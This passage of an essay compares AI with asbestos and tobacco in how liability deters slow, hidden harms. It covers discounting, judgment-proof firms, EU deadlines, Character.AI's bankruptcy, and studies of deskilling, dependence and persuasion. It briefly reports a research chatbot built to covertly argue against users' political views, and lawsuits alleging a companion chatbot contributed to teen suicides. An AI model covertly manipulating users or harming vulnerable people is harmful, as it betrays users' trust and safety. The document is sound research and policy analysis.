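In the 1930s, the prospect of liability mainly made asbestos executives more secretive. Johns-Manville settled claims quietly, and the industry wanted control over its research partly to defend itself against future claims. Calhoun and Hiller argue that the threat of lawsuits can lead managers to withhold information from the people they have harmed. The senior executives behind the original plan all died before facing the consequences.

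Even a company that foresaw the eventual payments perfectly might have given them little weight, because the present-value formula discounts distant payments. The 12% and 4% discount rates are illustrative.

| Payment | Seen from | Worth at 12% | Worth at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borel's $79,436, due in 1973 | 1936 | $1,200 | $18,600 |
| Johns-Manville's trust, if $3 billion was due in 1986 | 1936 | $10 million | $422 million |
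| Tobacco settlement, if the companies paid $206 billion in 25 equal amounts from 1999 | 1950 | $280 million | $20 billion |

Discounted at 12% a year, even the Johns-Manville trust's cost of roughly $3 billion looks manageable. At 4%, its present value would have been more than ten times the company's 1925 sales of about $40 million, and a patient company that foresaw it would have changed its business. Johns-Manville's executives almost certainly didn't expect to pay anything like $3 billion, since workers rarely sued and only one asbestos case reached an appeals court before 1970. Discounting may therefore have mattered less in the 1930s than the apparently tiny chance of having to pay.

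The chance of a lawsuit could stay small even after the science was clear. In a case against Philip Morris, a Los Angeles jury estimated that only one in 28,000 Californians with a tobacco-related disease ever sues. *Fighting Tobacco Smoking* explains that the jury multiplied a typical award of $1 million by 28,000 to make the company face the full cost of its conduct. Philip Morris appealed the resulting $28 billion in punitive damages.

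### Later conduct by the same companies

Johns-Manville began putting health warnings on its asbestos products in 1964, nine years before the *Borel* ruling. Calhoun and Hiller attribute the change to Selikoff's research, which the company could no longer keep from the public. The evidence in Borel's case was that no manufacturer had warned insulation workers at any time during his career, so the labels may not have reached them. Asbestos remained a major ingredient in most of the company's products until the mid-1980s, when its use fell rapidly, shortly after the bankruptcy filing. This timing fits the idea that liability eventually drove the company out of asbestos, but by then most of the harm to earlier workers could no longer be prevented.

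The tobacco settlement changed the conduct it specifically banned. Between 1998 and 2005, spending on outdoor advertising fell from $353 million to $10 million in 2005 dollars. Spending on price promotions, which the settlement allowed, rose from $3.4 billion to $10.6 billion. The payments gave companies little reason to make a safer product, because they would owe the same amount per pack for a harmless cigarette as for any other.

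The settlement also did not persuade the courts that the companies had reformed. The US government sued them for racketeering in 1999. Before the trial, Judge Gladys Kessler rejected their argument that they were not reasonably likely to commit further violations (*U.S. v. Philip Morris USA*). In 2006, according to Judge Sentelle in a later appeal, she found that they had conspired for decades to deny the health effects of smoking. The D.C. Circuit upheld the manufacturers' liability in *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc*.

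Smoking did decline. Rabin, in *Tobacco Control Strategies*, gives most of the credit to public information, smoke-free rules and taxes, and thinks litigation was somewhat less successful. Litigation overlaps with these policies, because the settlement worked like a tax, and Engstrom and Rabin (2020) argue that lawsuits can sometimes speed up regulation. But higher prices protected people by making them smoke less, which is different from giving the companies a reason to sell something safer.

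### Conduct in other industries

There is little sign that other industries learned to act early. *Social Studies of Science and denialism* describes the tobacco industry's methods as a playbook that others later adopted, and *The science of spin* includes opioids and brain injuries in American football among its examples of manufactured doubt. DuPont's officials held their 1984 meeting about PFOA only 21 months after Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy, which was the most prominent warning about delayed liability available to them.

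As with DuPont, these examples are a biased sample, because studies of corporate deception leave out companies that acted in time. Some are also poor tests of whether the asbestos and tobacco payments deterred other companies. Makers of the insecticide DDT, for example, were disputing its dangers well before those payments.

RAND gives a more specific reason to doubt that asbestos litigation deterred other companies. As the original manufacturers went bankrupt, lawyers pursued companies that had been less involved with asbestos, and by 2002 the defendants came from 75 of the 83 industries in the government's classification. If executives think they will have to pay however they behave, they have no reason to be more careful. The Los Angeles Times' *Asbestos Suits Become More Widespread* reports that an earlier version of the RAND study concluded that the litigation no longer deterred companies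 from putting profits ahead of workers' health.

### Comparing AI with asbestos and tobacco

Calhoun and Hiller call an injury "insidious" when its cause is hard to see. They list four features that can hide the cause: a long latency, harm to only some of the people exposed, a higher risk of problems that also have other causes, and victims scattered through the population. An AI tutoring program that stunted some pupils' skills could have all four. But the comparison with asbestos and tobacco understates the danger of AI in some ways and overstates it in others.

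Exposure should be easier to trace with AI than it was with asbestos. Borel handled products from many manufacturers over 33 years and had no record of how much dust he had inhaled from each company's products. A chatbot company can record every conversation with its date and model version. Such logs could shorten the attribution stage by showing what a pupil saw, though not what the pupil would have learned without the program. The company would also control the logs, and it might delete old conversations to save money or protect privacy, or withhold them as the asbestos companies withheld their research.

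Exposure to AI is harder to define than exposure to asbestos. An asbestos fibre from 1936 was much the same as one from 1969, so doctors could compare workers by their years in the trade. AI companies change their products every few months. A child who used the same tutoring program from age eight to eighteen would have used 40 versions if a new one came out every three months. By the time a ten-year study of the first version was finished, the company could reasonably reply that it had stopped selling that version long ago. A shorter study might find nothing because the harm had not yet appeared, as happened in 1945.

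Frequent updates also make a harmful model easier to remove than asbestos, which stayed in walls and ships for decades. A company can replace the model for all its users within a day or so, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. And because A/B tests assign versions at random, a long enough test could find the cause of a slow harm much more reliably than Doll and Hill could by comparing people who had chosen to smoke with people who had not. But the company would have to keep some users on an old version for years.

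Most slow harms from AI have no equivalent of a signature disease. Suppose 10% of pupils would reach eighteen without some important skill anyway, and a tutoring program raises this to 15%. Then $R$ is 1.5, and the program causes a third of the cases. It has harmed five pupils in every hundred, but no individual pupil can show that it probably caused their own lack of the skill. Smokers with lung cancer had a stronger case, and they still lost their lawsuits for four decades. Causation is easier to prove where a transcript closely links a conversation to an injury, as it may in some lawsuits over suicides.

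Warnings about AI came unusually early. People had used asbestos commercially for about forty years before a doctor reported the first case of asbestosis, whereas AI companies and governments are already publishing long lists of possible harms. These warnings could strengthen future legal claims against AI companies. In *Borel*, the court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert and said they had a duty to test their products, so a company that had described a danger in its own prospectus would struggle to argue later that nobody could have foreseen it.

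But early warnings could also help AI companies. Tobacco firms escaped liability partly by arguing that smokers knew the risk, and an AI company could point to its published warnings. This defence would be weaker against a pupil whose school chose the program, or against someone who never used it. Many current warnings about AI are also very general. The asbestos companies had X-rays of scarred lungs in the 1930s, but an AI company can't work out which product to fix from a statement that AI might weaken people's skills.

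AI companies might also find it harder than cigarette makers to pass on the cost of old harms, because their customers can often switch models quickly and a new rival would have no old liabilities. If courts charged each company for its own past products, they could go bankrupt like Johns-Manville rather than survive like Philip Morris. An industry-wide settlement funded by a fee on future use would be much easier for the companies to survive. But it would give them little reason to make one model safer than another unless the fee depended on how much harm each model did.

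## Why late claims often go unpaid

Johns-Manville's bankruptcy left a trust to pay the company's victims. Other late claims go unpaid because the company responsible never had enough money or has closed, or because the victim has missed a legal deadline. A company may therefore never have to pay a distant penalty, which weakens the incentive further than discounting alone.

### Owing more than the company has

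The legal economist Steven Shavell argued in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that a company has too little reason to be careful if it could do more harm than it can pay for. Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company can lose only the $10 billion it has, so its own expected loss is $100 million. It would refuse to pay $200 million for a safety measure that removed the risk, even though the measure would prevent $1 billion of expected damage.

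A company that bears a tenth of the damage it causes doesn't necessarily spend only a tenth of what it should on safety. *The Judgment Proof Opportunity* (van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon, 1997) models a company that keeps adding to its safety budget until the last dollar saves it exactly one dollar in expected damages. The shortfall depends on how much further spending would reduce accidents. If doubling the budget always halved the number of accidents, for example, the company would spend about 32% of the right amount and have about 3.2 times as many accidents as it would with the right budget.

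Beard, another economist, objected in 1990 that such companies might take enough care, or even too much. A company bankrupted by an accident would lose any money it had kept, so a dollar spent on safety costs it slightly less than a dollar. Van 't Veld and colleagues reply that sensible owners would pay spare money to themselves as dividends, out of the victims' reach, so safety spending would cost them the full amount. Their reply assumes that the company has no debt and acts in its shareholders' interests. Even if that reply fails, Beard's effect is tiny for rare accidents. With a 1% risk, it lowers the cost of each dollar spent on safety by about one cent, while the company in Shavell's example ignores 90 cents of every dollar of damage.

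Dividends matter even more when the bill comes late, because victims can collect only what the company still has at that point. The present-value formula then becomes

$$V = \frac{p \times \min(L,\, W_t)}{(1+r)^{t}}$$

where $W_t$ is what the company is worth in year $t$, when the bill arrives. As before, $p$ is the chance of having to pay, $L$ is the full amount and $r$ is the discount rate.

Suppose the $100 billion bill would come due in 20 years and the discount rate is 12%. If the company pays out all its profits and is still worth $10 billion then, the expected penalty is worth about $10 million today. If it keeps its profits and grows by 12% a year, it will be worth $96 billion and can pay nearly all of the bill, so the expected penalty is worth $100 million today. Taking ordinary dividends therefore lets the owners avoid nine-tenths of the expected penalty.

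### Moving the danger to a smaller company

A company can also have a poorer one do its dangerous work. *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards* (Ringleb and Wiggins, 1990) argues that slow hazards encourage this because the eventual damages are large and the long delay gives companies many ways to avoid paying them.

If a manufacturer's tank cleaners are likely to develop cancer 25 years later, the manufacturer can hire a small contractor to employ them instead. By the time the cleaners fall ill, the contractor may have paid out its profits and closed. Because the disease develops slowly, a company can still move its assets after the exposure, whereas it would have to make such arrangements before an explosion.

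Ringleb and Wiggins tested whether larger companies were using small firms to avoid lawsuits. They used a regression, a statistical method for separating the influence of several factors, to study the entry of small firms into the American economy between 1967 and 1980, a period when liability rules changed. A 2002 reprint of their paper links the change in rules to "substantial changes" in how fast small corporations entered hazardous industries. Other scholars usually cite an estimated increase of about 20% in the number of small corporations. This evidence is indirect, because the number of small firms can grow for many reasons besides larger companies trying to avoid lawsuits.

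Some companies in oil shipping were fairly open about trying to avoid liability. The US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 effectively removed the dollar limits on liability for spills. Van ’t Veld and colleagues describe shippers preparing to split their fleets into companies that owned one ship each, so that a spill could cost them only that ship. Single-ship companies owned 29.6% of the ocean-going tankers trading in the United States in 1980 and 45.5% in 1991, though some of this increase may predate the law. A Texas oil trader offered to own refiners' oil while it was at sea, and so take on the liability, for at least ten cents a barrel. Oil spills are sudden, and a slow hazard would give companies even more time to limit their liability in these ways.

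Larger companies don't always shrink when they face the prospect of large future claims. Gormley and Matsa (2011), in *Growing Out of Trouble?*, studied 2,209 firms between 1980 and 2006, when scientists identified 121 chemicals as carcinogens. Firms whose workers were already exposed to one of these chemicals suddenly faced the prospect of large claims if those workers later fell ill. Within a few years, the exposed firms were on average about 10% larger than similar unexposed firms.

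The growth came from firms at high risk of bankruptcy, which grew 38–48% more than similar firms, while those at low risk did not grow. At least half of the growth came from buying other companies, often large ones in unrelated industries that produced plenty of cash.

These purchases could help future victims, since a bigger company can pay more, but shareholders seem to have liked them less. The exposed firms paid takeover premiums 13.7 percentage points higher than other buyers did, and their shares performed 1.3 percentage points worse when they announced the deals. Gormley and Matsa think managers were partly protecting their own jobs. Firms with stronger outside control over management paid more money to shareholders instead of growing, which left less for anyone who might later sue.

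This finding is evidence against the idea that companies give little weight to distant costs, since the managers responded to claims that might not arrive for many years. But they responded by changing the company's finances, and buying an unrelated business does not protect a worker who is still breathing in a carcinogen.

The two studies can both be right, because Ringleb and Wiggins studied new small firms and Gormley and Matsa followed existing ones. Gormley and Matsa also point out that creating a subsidiary may not protect the parent company, since courts can hold a parent responsible for a subsidiary's debts. Even a full separation may not protect the parent. DuPont spun off Chemours in 2015, but DuPont's other successors are still helping to pay for its pollution.

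Insurance often wouldn't have paid late claims either. Gormley and Matsa report that policies for large risks, when companies could get them at all, typically covered only lawsuits filed during the policy period. A company insured throughout the 1980s might therefore have had no cover for a lawsuit filed in 2005.

### Deadlines for bringing a claim

Even a wealthy company may owe nothing if the victim sues too late. The law sets a limitation period for most claims, often a few years long, because witnesses forget, documents disappear, and companies want to know when they can no longer be sued over old disputes. If the period began on the day of exposure, it would usually end before a latent injury appeared. Many courts therefore apply the discovery rule, under which the period begins only when the victim knows, or reasonably should know, about the injury and its cause.

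The discovery rule could leave a company open to lawsuits indefinitely. Some laws therefore add a long-stop period, which American lawyers call a statute of repose. It usually starts when the product is sold and ends on a fixed date, even if nobody has noticed the harm.

Clarence Borel, the insulation worker in the asbestos case, was diagnosed in 1969 after 33 years in the trade. If a ten-year long-stop had applied to each sale, he could have sued that year only over products sold since 1959. A 25-year long-stop would have let him sue over products sold since 1944. Even 25 years is short for asbestos, because the median latency among Dutch mesothelioma patients was 49 years from exposure.

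### The European Union's new deadlines

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It covers software, including AI systems that run in the cloud. Victims have to show that the product was defective and harmed them, but not that the company was careless.

Victims have three years to sue from when they knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. They must also sue within ten years of the product going on the market or into service. That limit extends to 25 years if they couldn't sue within ten because a personal injury was slow to appear. The 1985 directive, which still governs older products, has no such extension.

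The next table shows how these deadlines apply to the AI dosing system if a clinic's system goes into service on 1 January 2027 and the company never substantially modifies it. The table leaves out national rules that can pause the three-year period.

| What happens | Injury becomes apparent | Cause becomes known | Last chance to sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold overdose | March 2028 | March 2028 | March 2031 |
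| Kidneys fail after eight years | July 2035 | July 2035 | January 2037 |
| Hidden kidney damage causes symptoms only after 13 years | July 2040 | July 2040 | July 2043 |
| Kidneys fail after eight years, but doctors blame other drugs | July 2035 | July 2040 | Probably January 2037 |

In the second row, the long-stop cuts the victim's three years to about 18 months. The last victim probably loses the right to sue three and a half years before learning what went wrong, because the extension is for injuries that are slow to appear. This injury was obvious in 2035, and only its cause was hidden. A court might read the rule more generously, but the wording helps victims much more with slow detection than with slow attribution.

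The directive also leaves out many of the harms that AI might cause slowly. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used only for work, and loss of data that isn't used professionally. Financial loss, discrimination or invasion of privacy alone is not enough for a claim. A pupil whose tutoring program left them worse at writing probably has no claim unless they also have a recognised medical condition. A business whose staff have lost their skills can't claim under the directive, because only individuals can.

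A company can also defend itself by showing that scientific knowledge was not advanced enough to reveal the defect while the product was under its control. Member states may limit this defence. Where it applies, it could help the maker of a product whose long-term effects nobody had been able to study.

Software updates make the deadlines harder to work out. The ten-year period restarts if the company substantially modifies the product, and an update or an AI system's continued learning can count as a substantial modification. The modification must generally change the risk in a way the original risk assessment didn't foresee, unless product-safety rules set a different test. Minor updates don't restart the period, but the company is responsible for defects they introduce and for failing to provide necessary safety updates.

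Replacing an AI product's whole model might well restart the ten-year period for people harmed by the new version, but anyone harmed by an old version would still have the old deadline. If the dosing system went through 40 versions, a patient might have to show which one caused the harm before a court could decide whether the claim was in time.

The directive makes it harder to leave liability with a small company. If a start-up builds a companion chatbot on a large developer's model and the model is defective, a victim may be able to sue the developer as the maker of a defective component. But if every company responsible is insolvent or has ceased to exist, the directive allows member states to set up compensation schemes but doesn't require them to.

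### Character.AI

Character.AI, whose app lets people talk to chatbots modelled on celebrities and fictional characters, went bankrupt about five years after its launch. Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, who had worked on AI at Google, started the company in 2021. It was soon valued at $1 billion after raising $150 million, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026).

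In 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Other families also sued, and in early 2026 the company agreed to settle five cases, including Garcia's. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026.

The lawsuits may have contributed to the bankruptcy, but they don't seem to have been the main cause. The chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the company mentioned its legal costs in its filings, but also described a business that would have been unsustainable even without them.

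The company's finances support this. Court papers summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) show that it spent $10 million a month on computing power in 2025, while its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. By August 2026 it was still losing $8–9 million a month.

The reason the company failed makes little difference to someone with a late claim. According to the company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), a firm called Smirks and Pangs won the app, brand and AI models at a December auction with a bid of over $32 million, and Disney won a licence to some of the company's intellectual property for $20 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that only $24.7 million of the larger bid is cash.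 The court is due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

Together the bids are worth about 5% of the company's 2023 valuation and are close to the lower limit of its debts, which Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts at more than $50 million. Lenders with collateral and the costs of the bankruptcy are generally paid before people with injury claims. It is too early to know what those people will receive, and some of the private lawsuits are continuing.

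The company asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of all claims, as far as the law allows, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). A buyer can then run the same app without taking on the old debts, and people harmed before the sale have to seek payment from the proceeds. Someone who realises in 2035 that conversations in 2024 harmed them may find that this money has already gone to others.

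American courts don't always enforce such terms against people who couldn't have protected themselves. In 2016 a federal appeals court let some car owners sue the new General Motors over faulty ignition switches, despite a similar sale in 2009. The old company knew or should have known about the defect but didn't give the owners proper notice of the sale. A latent injury that nobody knew about in 2026 would be a harder case.

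Some of Character.AI's owners had taken their money out long before the bankruptcy. In August 2024, two months before Garcia sued, Google licensed the company's technology and rehired both founders. Google paid $2.7 billion, according to *The Wall Street Journal*, and most of the money went to shareholders. Nothing suggests that the owners did this to avoid lawsuits, but it affects later claimants much as dividends do in van ’t Veld and colleagues' model. The families also sued Google, which joined the settlements, so they may have benefited from having a richer defendant.

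The early lawsuits did lead to safety changes. Character.AI added pop-ups directing users to mental health resources and later stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The alleged harm had appeared quickly enough that the company was still in business to make these changes. If the same conversations had caused an illness that took ten years to show, the company might have gone bankrupt before the first diagnosis.

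Many young companies would not last long enough to pay for slow harms. A company with a 20% chance of closing each year has about an 11% chance of surviving for 10 years and a 0.4% chance of surviving for 25 years, the EU's longest deadline for suing. Even with a 5% yearly risk, its chance of surviving for 25 years is only about 28%. The right to sue for up to 25 years will therefore be worth much more against some AI companies than others.

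### Developers with more to lose

The largest AI developers, by contrast, are unlikely to be judgment-proof for anything short of a global disaster. Anthropic's market value at the end of November was $1.42 trillion, more than a thousand times what Character.AI was worth in 2023. Anthropic would have to take all of a possible $100 billion penalty into account, while the company in Shavell's example would count only a tenth of it.

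But Anthropic might not be able to pay claims as large as its market value. It has promised to spend far more than it has in cash and credit, and most of its market value depends on future profits. A scandal large enough to bring $100 billion in claims could also drive away customers and make raising money harder, so the company might be worth much less when it had to pay.

Courts may also be slow to make these companies pay. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that American injury cases can take several years or even decades to go from a claim to a final judgment. They add that judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they consider such liability unfair or bad for society. But they think the prospect of a long legal fight can itself make companies more careful, since litigation is expensive even for a defendant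 who wins.

A company's size is also a poor guide to how much money it will have decades later, as Johns-Manville's bankruptcy showed. A large AI developer could lose its market to a competitor, or pay most of its profits to shareholders, before anyone discovered a harm from the products it sells today. Even if it still had enough money to pay, it would have discounted the future penalty when it sold the products.

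## Harms that build up gradually

Some slow harms from AI may never produce a distinct injury that someone could sue over. A patient whose kidneys fail has such an injury, even if the deadline for suing has passed. But if a chatbot makes its users slightly worse at checking facts each month, there is no particular day when any of them has a reason to complain.

The company's own figures probably won't reveal the problem either. Companies usually compare a new version of a product with the current one, so if both weaken users' skills at the same rate, an A/B test will show no difference, however long it runs. Other people's expectations also shift. A teacher whose whole class has become a little worse at algebra may start to mark more generously, and a manager who began hiring graduates only recently can't compare them with those of ten years ago.

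Many companies may contribute to the same gradual harm. Someone might use one chatbot at work, another at home and a third built into their phone. If ten companies each caused a tenth of the harm, a company that fixed its own product would pay the full cost of that fix but remove only a tenth of the harm. It would also struggle to win customers with the improvement, because customers couldn't see it.

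Users may also like the feature that harms them. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes a study in which people preferred the more automated form of AI help because it was easier, although it helped their thinking less. This kind of harm can increase sales. For example, a hospital whose doctors have become worse at reading scans unaided has a stronger reason to renew its AI licence. A company that only followed demand could therefore make its product more harmful without meaning to.

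### Epistemic erosion, deskilling and dependence

Epistemic erosion is a decline in people's ability to form accurate beliefs, or in their habit of doing so. Suppose a man used to compare several sources before deciding whether a food supplement was safe, and now accepts whatever a chatbot tells him. If the chatbot is well informed, his beliefs may be more accurate than before, but he no longer has a way to notice when it is wrong.

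Deskilling is narrower because it concerns a particular task, such as solving equations or reading scans. Emotional dependence means relying on a chatbot for comfort or company and finding it hard to stop. These problems can occur separately, so a lonely person who talks to a chatbot every night may still be good at checking facts.

Researchers can measure deskilling by having people do a task without AI, and dependence with a questionnaire. Epistemic erosion is harder to measure because a good test would have to show whether people catch false claims in ordinary life without being told to look for them. The larger studies so far have measured skills, dependence or changes of opinion, so the evidence on epistemic erosion is mostly indirect.

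### How many people a trial needs

Suppose an AI product lowers some skill by 0.02 standard deviations a month, equivalent to 0.3 points on an IQ test. No user would notice that. But after five years at the same rate, the loss would be 1.2 standard deviations, and a person who started with an average score would score lower than about 88% of people did at the beginning.

A company could look for the loss by giving the product to one randomly chosen group and withholding it from another. The number of people it needs in each group is roughly

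$$n \approx \frac{16}{(0.02 \times m)^{2}}$$

where $m$ is the length of the trial in months. With that many people, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting the loss, using a test that would give a false alarm one time in twenty if the product were harmless.

| Length of trial | Loss by the end, in standard deviations | People in each group | People in each group if half the comparison group uses a rival product with the same effect |
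|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.02 | 40,000 | 160,000 |
| 3 months | 0.06 | 4,400 | 18,000 |
| 12 months | 0.24 | 280 | 1,100 |
| 24 months | 0.48 | 70 | 280 |

A twelve-month trial needs 1/144 as many people as a one-month trial because the loss is twelve times as large and the number of people needed falls with the square of the loss. In the last column, people in the comparison group turn to a competitor, which halves the difference between the groups, so the company needs four times as many people to detect it.

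Large AI companies have enough users for any of these trials. Bengio and colleagues put the number of people using leading AI systems at 700 million or more a week in early 2026. But a company's logs record only what people do with the product, so the company usually has no measure of their skill without it. It also has no comparison group of people who don't use the product. Customers would object to losing a product for a year, and those who gave it up by choice would probably differ from those who kept it.

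A company might also prefer not to know, as DuPont seemed to. If a trial found a loss, anyone who later sued could use the result as evidence.

### Doctors who use AI to find polyps

Colonoscopy is a good place to look for deskilling because hospitals already measure doctors' skill at it. Endoscopists examine the bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one. AI software can help by marking suspicious areas on the screen.

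A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in a *Lancet* journal covered 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI software. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

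If AI caused that fall, it did so within months, much faster than most people worried about deskilling assume. But nobody assigned doctors or patients at random, and the review notes that the season, a change in the mix of patients or an existing trend might explain the result. It found no other direct evidence on whether doctors lose skill after using AI.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a later Norwegian trial with a different result. The trial followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

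| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's detection rate changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection rates did not fall after AI was introduced.

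Both results could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once doctors stop using the software. If so, it would matter mainly when the software fails or they examine a patient without it.

The Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a lasting loss, though. For the experienced doctors, its confidence interval is consistent with a true detection rate after AI of about 23% to 31%, and 23% would be nearly as bad as the Polish result. The inexperienced doctors also gained an average of about 17 months of practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden some deskilling. And the trial counted polyps by size, because confirming adenomas would have required laboratory results.

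### Students who practise less

The best-known study of AI and thinking is too small to tell us much about slow harm. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) recorded electrical activity in the brains of 54 people as they wrote essays over three sessions. A third used a chatbot, a third used a search engine and the rest had no tools. The chatbot group showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions and had trouble quoting from their own essays. In a fourth session, 18 participants swapped conditions, and those who had previously used the chatbot still seemed less engaged when writing unaided. Kosmyna and colleagues call this "cognitive debt".

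In their comment on that study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate that it needed about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. They also found that it reports one fourth-session result in opposite directions in two places, and doesn't make clear how it corrected for running up to a thousand statistical tests. In the study, people who used a search engine could quote their essays as well as people who used no tool, which doesn't fit well with the idea that handing work to any tool builds up cognitive debt.

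The formula for trial size similarly shows that a study with 18 people in each group can reliably detect only a difference of about 0.94 standard deviations. At 0.02 standard deviations a month, a loss that large would take almost four years to build up, and this study lasted four months. The difficulty with quoting may be real, but people who have let a chatbot write their essay would have trouble quoting it from the start, even without any gradual decline.

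The strongest evidence of a slow decline in skill comes from ALEKS, a mathematics platform with more than four million students a year, which had both a measure of skill and something to compare it with. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten years of its records. Students can paste a word problem into a chatbot within seconds, but graph problems are harder to outsource because students have to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen. The researchers therefore compared these two types of question, instead of comparing people who used AI with people who didn't.

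Before ChatGPT came out, the time students spent on word problems and on graph problems followed similar trends. Over the next eleven quarters, college students' time on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. It fell by 31.3% among high school students and by 9% among middle school students, and hardly changed among fifth graders, who are about ten. The gap did not appear in supervised placement tests.

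The researchers then looked at 6,698 answers to randomly assigned questions in supervised tests. Over the same eleven quarters, the odds of a correct answer on word problems fell by 25% relative to graph problems. A drop of that size would take a 60% success rate down to about 53%. In unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85%, presumably because students were getting help from AI.

With a starting point of 60%, the decline in any one quarter would be about 0.6 percentage points. A school checking its results each term would have attributed a drop that small to chance.

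This evidence has weaknesses too. The confidence interval for the fall in odds runs from 2% to 44%, the data don't show which students used AI, and four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS. But an explanation other than AI would need to account for both worse results on word problems under supervision and better results without it, which a change in the curriculum wouldn't do.

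Most importantly for incentives, a company other than the chatbot's seller found the decline. OpenAI could see that students were using ChatGPT for homework but could not see their later test results. Even if it had run its own trial, it might have measured only students' scores while they practiced with the chatbot and concluded that it helped them learn. Rismanchian and colleagues cite an experiment by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand students, in which access to GPT-4 raised scores during practice by 48% but lowered scores by 17% on a later exam taken without AI.

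### A month with a chatbot

OpenAI did help run a trial on emotional dependence, in the month-long study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that found worse outcomes among the heaviest users. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports that the researchers registered their questions in advance and paid each participant $100. Participants used text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and had personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations.

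*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports that after four weeks, participants were on average slightly less lonely, but they spent less time with other people and had become more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The changes were small. The coefficient was −0.02 for loneliness, on a scale from 1 to 4, and 0.10 for dependence, on a scale from 1 to 5.

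Every participant used a chatbot, so the trial can't show that chatbots caused the changes in loneliness and socialising. The researchers acknowledge that holidays or the time of year might explain them. The trial could compare one style of chatbot with another, which helps in choosing a voice but not in deciding whether people would be better off talking to a friend. A comparison group that didn't use a chatbot would be the most commercially awkward group for a chatbot company to include.

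The results also show how a gradual harm might feel pleasant at first. Someone who feels less lonely after a month is likely to keep subscribing. If they also see their friends a little less each month, they might be lonelier after three years than when they started, but a four-week trial is too short to measure that.

### Slow persuasion

The best evidence against slow erosion comes from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), in which Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

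Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On a yes-or-no version of the question, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

This seriously challenges the assumption that small influences must add up. The researchers had designed the chatbot to change people's minds, and it had two months to do so. An ordinary commercial chatbot with a slight accidental bias should have even less effect. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because people can avoid openly persuasive conversations.

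Such experiments do find very large effects. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with champion debaters, professional canvassers and other people in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, and raised nearly three times as much money for charity as the canvassers. Their main advantage was speed. When the researchers made the AI write messages of human length at human speed, experts who had received coaching could match it. A chatbot that only slips in an argument when the subject comes up has much less chance to use that advantage.

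Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that AI's power to persuade has not shown up in the real world, although any political campaign could use it. The Oxford researcher Felix Simon makes a milder version of this argument in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026). A slow effect would not be visible in any single election, but this makes the claim of slow harm almost impossible to test. Anyone who relies on that claim ought to explain what evidence would change their mind.

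The eight-week result rules out fast persuasion much more firmly than slow persuasion. A shift of 0.034 standard deviations in eight weeks is about 0.018 a month, almost the same as the loss in the detection example. If it continued at that rate for five years, it would exceed one standard deviation. There is no particular reason to expect this, since people's views may settle or drift back. The shift may not even be real. If the three groups were of equal size, the formula suggests that the smallest effect the trial could reliably detect was about 0.12 standard deviations, or somewhat less after adjusting for people's original opinions.

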